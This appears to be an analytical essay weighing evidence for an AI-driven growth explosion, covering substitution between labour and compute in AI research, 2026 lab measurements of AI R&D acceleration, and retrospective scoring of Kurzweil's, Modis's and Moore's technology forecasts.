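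Thorstad is probably right that ideas get harder to find, but the supply of research may grow even faster than the difficulty. He acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns. His argument works better against the assumption that favourable returns will last. The table uses the same 14 percent for every doubling. If that figure rose as the easy ideas ran out, growth could accelerate for a few doublings and then slow.

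He also objects that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process, just as Amdahl's law limits the gain from extra cores. Hardware requires mines, factories and electricity, and nobody could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. Physical limits will eventually stop growth, but silicon may have room for about 12 more doublings of computing per dollar, so a large acceleration could come first.

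In 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten argued on the blog of CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, that computing power had grown about 60 percent a year for decades, a roughly ten-billion-fold improvement, without fundamentally changing human existence. He attributed this to people valuing things such as health more than computing power, and to each doubling of computing power improving health only a little.

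That history is good evidence that fast growth in computing doesn't have to transform society. It is weaker evidence about machines that do research, because for nearly all of that time people made the discoveries, using computers as tools.

Felten's other example is chess. Ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, he suggests, intelligence I might grow according to

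dI/dt = log I

which makes I grow roughly as t × log t. Between t = 100 and t = 1,000, intelligence would then rise only about 15-fold. Thorstad cites similar results for Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and models of oil reservoirs, where exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains.

However, whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. Under the chess rating system, a player rated 100 points above another should win 64 percent of the time, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

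Measures of AI progress show the same ambiguity. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete doubles about every four months. Neither scale measures how much a better model speeds up the research behind the next one, which is what matters for an explosion.

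### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the software loop

People who expect a rapid acceleration reply that software can improve without new chip factories. If a new algorithm lets a model do the same work with half the computing, existing chips can run twice as many AI researchers. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, tried to estimate how far this could go by asking how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. If it doubles more than once, fully automated software research speeds up even with a fixed stock of chips.

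Their best guess was 1.2, within a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so the evidence is consistent with both a slowdown and an explosion. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

The main objection is that AI researchers learn by training models, which takes chips. A thousand extra researchers achieve little if they are all waiting for the same computers. Economists represent this with a formula such as

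speed of research = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where L is labour, C is computing and both start at 1. The number ρ shows how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is −1 and the amount of computing stays fixed, even unlimited labour only doubles the speed of research. If ρ is −0.5, the most it can do is quadruple it. As ρ approaches zero the ceiling disappears, and a hundredfold increase in labour makes research ten times as fast.

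In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether labour can replace computing in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour could readily replace computing in one version of their model, but not in another that accounted for how large the leading AI models had become. Because the two versions gave opposite results, nobody can tell from past spending whether a shortage of chips would stop the software loop.

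Davidson argues that AI researchers could get around a shortage of computing power by choosing experiments more carefully, stopping failing ones early and testing ideas on small models. In an experiment at Anthropic, teams of Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of a performance gap for about $18,000 of computing, while two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. If many small-scale discoveries fail to transfer, researchers will still need large, expensive tests.

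Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested an intermediate case in which the speed of research is roughly

L^0.55 × C^0.45

With the same chips, doubling the speed then takes about three and a half times as much labour. There is no absolute ceiling, but computing still matters almost as much as labour.

### The slower loop through chips

Software research can go through a full cycle in weeks, because developers can test a change and use it as soon as it works, but chips take years. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Even when a factory is ready, a finished chip design needs months of manufacturing and testing.

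These delays limit what faster design can achieve. Suppose a new generation of chips takes 24 months, half for design and half for manufacturing and testing. If AI makes design ten times as fast, the total falls to about 13 months. Even instant design would leave 12 months, so the pace could at most double until AI also sped up manufacturing.

Only the chip loop directly changes the price-performance that Kurzweil and Jurvetson chart. Better software lowers the price of an answer, but a dollar still buys the same number of calculations per second. Software could affect chip prices only indirectly, by increasing demand for chips.

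AI has contributed somewhat to chip design. AlphaChip, a Google system, arranges the blocks of circuitry on a chip. Google has used it for several generations of its TPUs and reports that it made the wires on one of them, the v6e, about 6 percent shorter than in human experts' layouts. Some outside engineers dispute whether it does better than commercial design software. AlphaEvolve, a Gemini-based agent that searches for better algorithms, simplified an arithmetic circuit for a later TPU.

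AlphaEvolve also improved the software that runs on the chips. Playtech.ro's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that AlphaEvolve made one multiplication routine 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1 percent. The routine must have accounted for only about a twentieth of training time. Large gains in one part of a system often yield much smaller gains overall.

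None of these gains is large compared with the 49 percent annual rise in AI chips' price-performance. That rate is also close to the long-run average, so AI hasn't visibly accelerated the trend. But the chips on sale in 2025 were designed earlier, when AI was much less capable, so an effect could still appear later.

### What AI companies measured in 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90 percent of the work, but it wasn't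 fully autonomous in any area.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

The index measures a share of the work, not the speed of progress. If 26 percent of the work suddenly took no time and nothing else changed, all the work together would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the rest, but it could be smaller if people spend the time they save checking Claude's work or waiting for chips.

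More AI labour can also go into work of little value. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In April Claude made more than 800 fixes that, by one engineer's estimate, would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have done that work without Claude, so counting it as four years of progress would be misleading. Anthropic also expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it.

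METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the speed of progress directly, using Anthropic's internal data from August to October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated overall that capabilities were improving about twice as fast, but didn't rule out 1.3 or three times. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

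This is the strongest public evidence that the software loop has begun to work, but outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

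In informal polls, the employees gave much higher estimates, saying the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In one of METR's experiments in 2025, programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Even if the employees were right, 12 times as much labour would make progress only about four times as fast under Greenblatt's formula.

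METR saw no sign that algorithms, chips or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its view of these obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. If progress stayed at twice its old speed, the index would follow a steeper straight line. An explosion would require the pace to keep rising, and one year of faster progress is too short to show that it will.

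Google DeepMind was more cautious in its October safety report on the model Gemini 4 Argon. The company found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole, based partly on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75 percent of the production code, but about 88 percent of changes still needed human work. The company's index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing.

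Google's index rose 30 percent faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so there may have been a modest speed-up or none. A 30 percent gain would match the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, so the two companies' findings conflict less than they first appear to.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August, went further in a late-November interview with the Financial Times. He attributed the recent jump in capabilities and faster model releases to progress in AI that helps improve AI, according to Acento's *Salto en capacidades de IA se debe al autodesarrollo*. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) points out that he gave no figure for the effect's size. He also credited investments and decisions made six or seven months earlier, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*.

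Kavukcuoglu may have been describing a real change, because Google had released several more Gemini 4 models since the October report. But he had a commercial reason to emphasise progress. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day in October after investors questioned its plan to spend $205 billion on AI in 2026. The October report is stronger evidence because it includes measurements, though it doesn't cover what happened afterwards.

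## How dated forecasts from both sides have turned out

The price of computing has fallen more slowly than Kurzweil predicted, although his forecast of human-level AI by 2029 still looks plausible. Transistor counts and internet use rose far above the ceilings Modis predicted. Moore predicted the pace of progress well but repeatedly expected it to end sooner than it did.

### The price of a brain's worth of computing

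The formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* predicted that $1,000 would buy 1.1 × 10^16 calculations per second in 2023, slightly more than Kurzweil thinks a brain requires, and ten times as much by the start of 2026. But he told Science Friday that the newest machine on his own chart, Google's TPU v5e chip of 2023, does 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.35 × 10^14 for $1,000. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay marking the twentieth anniversary of Kurzweil's book, puts the shortfall at two orders of magnitude. Adjusted for inflation, the shortfall is nearer 50-fold, if the formula's dollars are those of 2005.

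Epoch AI's figures extend the comparison to the end of 2025. Dividing its bit-operations by eight gives the number of 8-bit operations.

| Date | Chip | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Kurzweil's formula | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | TPU v5e (Kurzweil's figure) | 2.1 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 50-fold |
| End of 2025 | Average AI chip sold | 2.9 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 380-fold |
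| End of 2025 | TPU v6e | 7.5 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 150-fold |

*All amounts are in 2005 dollars.*

Counting 4-bit operations instead would only double the 2025 figures. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, Kurzweil cited a newer Nvidia chip that does half a trillion calculations per second, apparently per dollar. That is only a twentieth of what he had forecast for 2023.

The 50-fold shortfall in 2023 has three causes. First, Kurzweil's curve was already about 2.6 times too high in 2005, judging by the 11,200-fold gain he reports since then. Second, the curve had price-performance doubling every 14 months in 2005. Had that pace continued, the gain by 2023 would have been about 60,000-fold, or 5.3 times the actual one. Third, Kurzweil expected the pace to quicken, which added another factor of 3.7.

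The gap is still widening because the acceleration that Kurzweil's formula predicts has not happened. By 2023 the formula implied a doubling every 11 months. Epoch AI measured doubling times of 1.7 years for the AI chips sold since then and, in *Trends in machine learning hardware*, 2.1 years for the graphics processors used in machine learning. Extending Nordhaus's average postwar growth rate from 2005 to 2023 would have been a much simpler and more accurate forecast. It gives a 3,300-fold gain, about a third of the actual figure, while Kurzweil's formula gives 20 times the actual figure.

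The table shows when computing would reach Kurzweil's thresholds if the best chips kept improving at Epoch AI's measured rate and no physical limit stopped them.

| What the money buys | Kurzweil's date | Date at one doubling every 1.7 years | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One brain for $1,000 | 2023 | 2032 | 9 years |
| One brain for one cent | 2037 | 2061 | 24 years |
| The human race for $1,000 | 2049 | 2089 | 40 years |

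The shortfall has probably mattered little to AI so far. At the price-performance Kurzweil reports for 2023, a brain's worth of computing cost about $74,000 instead of $1,000. That is too much for most households but trivial for a company that spends billions on chips.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, 2019 and 2029

Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described everyday life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split the account of 2009 into 172 statements, and nine volunteers graded them from true to false. They judged 42 percent true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. A separate group of volunteers judged 30 percent true and 57 percent false. Kurzweil's own review, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), counted 127 of 147 predictions as correct, or 86 percent.

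Some of the disagreement comes from how graders count predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel while local roads stayed conventional. Armstrong treated this as two statements, so a grader could mark the ambitious half false and the easy half true. Many of the statements also depend on one another, so a single mistake about computer hardware can make several false. Armstrong considered even 30 percent much better than chance, but nobody has established what score to expect from chance or from another forecaster.

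Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. In a second review, 34 volunteers graded 105 statements and judged 24 percent true or weakly true and 67 percent false or weakly false, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*. The volunteers agreed unanimously on five statements about lifelike virtual presence, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eye, judging all five false. The best-scoring statement was that a human underclass would still be an issue.

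Kurzweil did better on software than on hardware. He expected circuits made of three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes to be common by 2019, but silicon still dominates. He also expected computers to transcribe speech and translate conversations by then, and they became good at both only a few years before the deadline. A reader of Armstrong's review pointed out that nobody would have predicted this in 1999 by extrapolating from that year's language software.

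Many of Kurzweil's failed predictions for 2009 had come true by 2020, according to *Halfway to the Singularity*. Most of his predictions for 2019 should come true by 2029 if he is consistently ten years early, or by 2039 if change takes twice as long as he expects. The delays in the hardware table are longer for predictions that looked further ahead, which fits a slower pace better than a fixed delay. Some predictions come true for unrelated reasons. The pandemic moved most teaching online in 2020, for example, a change Kurzweil had predicted for 2019.

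Kurzweil's best-known forecast, human-level AI by 2029, isn't due yet. 이 (2026) reports in *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려* that he told a conference in San Francisco in April that human-level AI would certainly arrive by then, though he admitted its definition could be vague. A bet he made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor is more precise. Three judges must each question a computer and three people for two hours apiece, and the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human.

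Kurzweil may well win his bet. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, people chatted for five minutes with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and they picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time. Two hours with determined judges is a harder test, but models have improved greatly since the experiment.

Most of Kurzweil's contemporaries expected human-level AI much later than he did. By his own recollection on Science Friday, specialists at a Stanford conference on his forecast expected it in about a hundred years on average, and none expected it within 30. If his forecast proves right, the hardware trend he projected will be only part of the reason, because developers made up for expensive computing by spending more and finding better algorithms.

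In 2016 Kurzweil said that from about 2029, medicine would add a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. He now gives the date as 2032.

### Modis's ceilings

Modis wrote in 2012 that the number of transistors on a processor would rise less than eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s. He saw support for this in Poulson, an Intel processor due that year, because it fell below the exponential trend. Poulson had 3.1 billion transistors, so his limit was about 25 billion. Apple's M3 Max, a single chip from 2023, has 92 billion.

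Doubling every two years from Poulson's count would have given about 140 billion transistors by 2023. The M3 Max has about a third fewer than that, but about four times Modis's ceiling. Its count includes graphics circuits that Poulson lacked, which somewhat favors the exponential, but they are unlikely to account for a fourfold difference.

Modis used another method to reach a similar date for the Windows operating system. Windows XP had lasted longer than any other version, a little over five years, before Microsoft replaced it. Modis's rule was that life cycles are longest in the middle of a large S-curve, so XP marked the midpoint, and the time between versions should have kept shrinking until the series ended in the late 2020s. But Windows 10, released in 2015, lasted more than six years before Windows 11 replaced it. By the same rule, the midpoint would be at least 14 years later than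 Modis thought. However, a long interval can simply mean that Microsoft chose to update the existing version instead of selling a new one.

His internet forecasts were wrong by a wide margin, and not only for the United States. He expected use in the European Union to level off not much above 67 percent, but it is now about 90 percent or higher. For the rest of the world, he expected use to rise from 18 percent to a ceiling of 33 percent in ten years. Estimates from the International Telecommunication Union imply that use there passed 33 percent in about 2014 and was above 60 percent by 2022.

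Modis did say that the 33 percent wouldn't be permanent, because Africa, China and India would eventually come online. He expected about a decade of slow growth first, while those regions built the necessary networks. Instead, the number of users worldwide more than doubled between 2012 and 2022, as cheap smartphones and mobile networks let people go online without a computer or a telephone line.

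If American GDP had followed his S-curve, its annual increase would have started shrinking around 2013. Instead, the average annual increase, in 2017 dollars, rose from about $280 billion between 2000 and 2012 to about $470 billion between 2012 and 2019 and about $520 billion between 2019 and 2024. In percentage terms, GDP grew about 1.8 percent a year in the first period and 2.4 percent in the other two.

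Modis has a better case on productivity. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that American productivity rose 36 percent between 1990 and 2004 but only 18 percent between 2005 and 2019. This slowdown is evidence against the idea that technology makes the whole economy accelerate. But most of it came before the date Modis gave, and it doesn't point to a ceiling.

### Modis's milestones

Modis also forecast when the next great turning points in history would come after the internet, which he dates to 1995. His S-curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078. An exponential fitted to the same history put the next five in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with one every six days by 2022 and infinite change within a year after that.

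In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis checked the exponential forecast against its first three milestone dates, which he gave there as 2008, 2015 and 2018. He had seen no milestone and took this as confirmation that no singularity was coming. Modis (2024) raised the number of missing milestones to five in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, first published in 2022.

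Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet, and acknowledges that it came ten years earlier than the S-curve predicted. The S-curve had implied a wait of 38 years after the internet and the exponential a wait of 14, but the milestone came after 28. The S-curve was therefore closer by four years, a smaller advantage than the count of five missing milestones suggests.

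AI's early arrival also counts against the slowdown Modis expected. In his scheme, a shorter wait between milestones means more change, so the internet's contribution is about a third larger than his S-curve implied. Modis refitted the curve, moving its peak to roughly the time of AI's arrival and placing the next milestone in 2050–2052.

These results depend on Modis's judgement of what counts as a milestone. In 2012 he dismissed a suggestion that Facebook belonged on the list, yet his 2026 paper includes social media in the same milestone as AI. For 2033 he had suggested a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a human mission to Mars, a description broad enough to fit many outcomes. One of the lists behind the 2025 paper came from ChatGPT, though he checked and edited it. A fairer test would have other people agree on the criteria in advance.

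The failure of the exponential is also a weak test of Kurzweil's forecast, because Modis fitted that curve himself and it put infinite change more than 20 years before Kurzweil's date for the singularity. Modis accepted that the date could easily be wrong by more than 20 years.

### Forecasts of the end of Moore's Law

Moore was much less successful at predicting when the growth would end than at predicting its pace.

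| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected end |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | 1995 | After five more generations of chips |
| Joy | Before 2000 | About 2010 |
| Moore | 2003 | About 2013 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Before 2020 |
| Moore, cited by Modis | 2012 | About 2015, after three more generations |
| Moore | 2015 | About 2025 |

Modis presents Moore's estimate of three remaining generations as consistent with the five Moore expected in 1995. But manufacturers had completed those five by about 2006 and introduced three more by 2012. So Moore's estimate of what remained had hardly changed, even though the industry had already passed the limit he expected in 1995.

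The expected end may have kept moving because engineers can usually see obstacles more clearly than solutions. Moore could name the difficulties of printing finer lines, for example, but nobody knew which of several experimental methods would overcome them. Still, not every warning was wrong. Clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s, and Koomey's data suggest that transistor growth is now slowing too.

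These forecasts are hard to score because few of them define the end of Moore's Law. If it means that transistor counts stop rising, all the dates in the table that have passed were too early. If it means that doublings take longer than two years, Kurzweil's date of 2020 may have been about right. But he also expected three-dimensional circuits to take over by then, and flat silicon chips still do most of the world's computing.

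### How errors grow with time

A small error in a growth rate becomes a large error in a long forecast. If the forecast rate and the true rate differ by d, both compounded continuously, then after t years the forecast is wrong by a factor of

e^(d × t)

Kurzweil's 20-fold overestimate of the gain between 2005 and 2023 corresponds to a d of 0.17, or 17 percentage points a year. Modis's ceiling of 25 billion transistors was too low by a factor of 3.7 after 11 years, or 12 points a year. His error looks much smaller than Kurzweil's mainly because less time had passed. An error of 17 points a year compounds to a factor of 2.3 after five years and about 900 after 40.

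When growth is fast, a forecast can be far off on the level but only a few years off on the date. Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 was 50 times too high, but his formula had predicted the actual 2023 level for 2017, so he was only about six years early. A business planning when to launch a product could have tolerated that error. The same error is more serious for someone asking what $1,000 will buy in 2045, because it has another two decades to grow.

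Forecasts of a ceiling can fail more completely than forecasts of pace. An event predicted too early may still happen later, as many of Kurzweil's did. But once internet use outside America and Europe had passed 33 percent and kept climbing, no later date could make Modis's ceiling correct. Armstrong returned to Kurzweil's record in Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, which recommends wider margins of uncertainty for every kind of AI forecast. Kurzweil's dates and most of Modis's ceilings had no such margins.

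Sceptics' forecasts will soon be testable too. *Halfway to the Singularity* predicts that $1,000 will most likely buy between 10^15 and 10^16 calculations per second in 2045. The best AI chips of 2025 already provide 4.5 × 10^14 per $1,000 in current dollars. If this figure keeps growing by 49 percent a year, it will pass the bottom of that range around the end of 2027 and the top in about 2033, twelve years before 2045.
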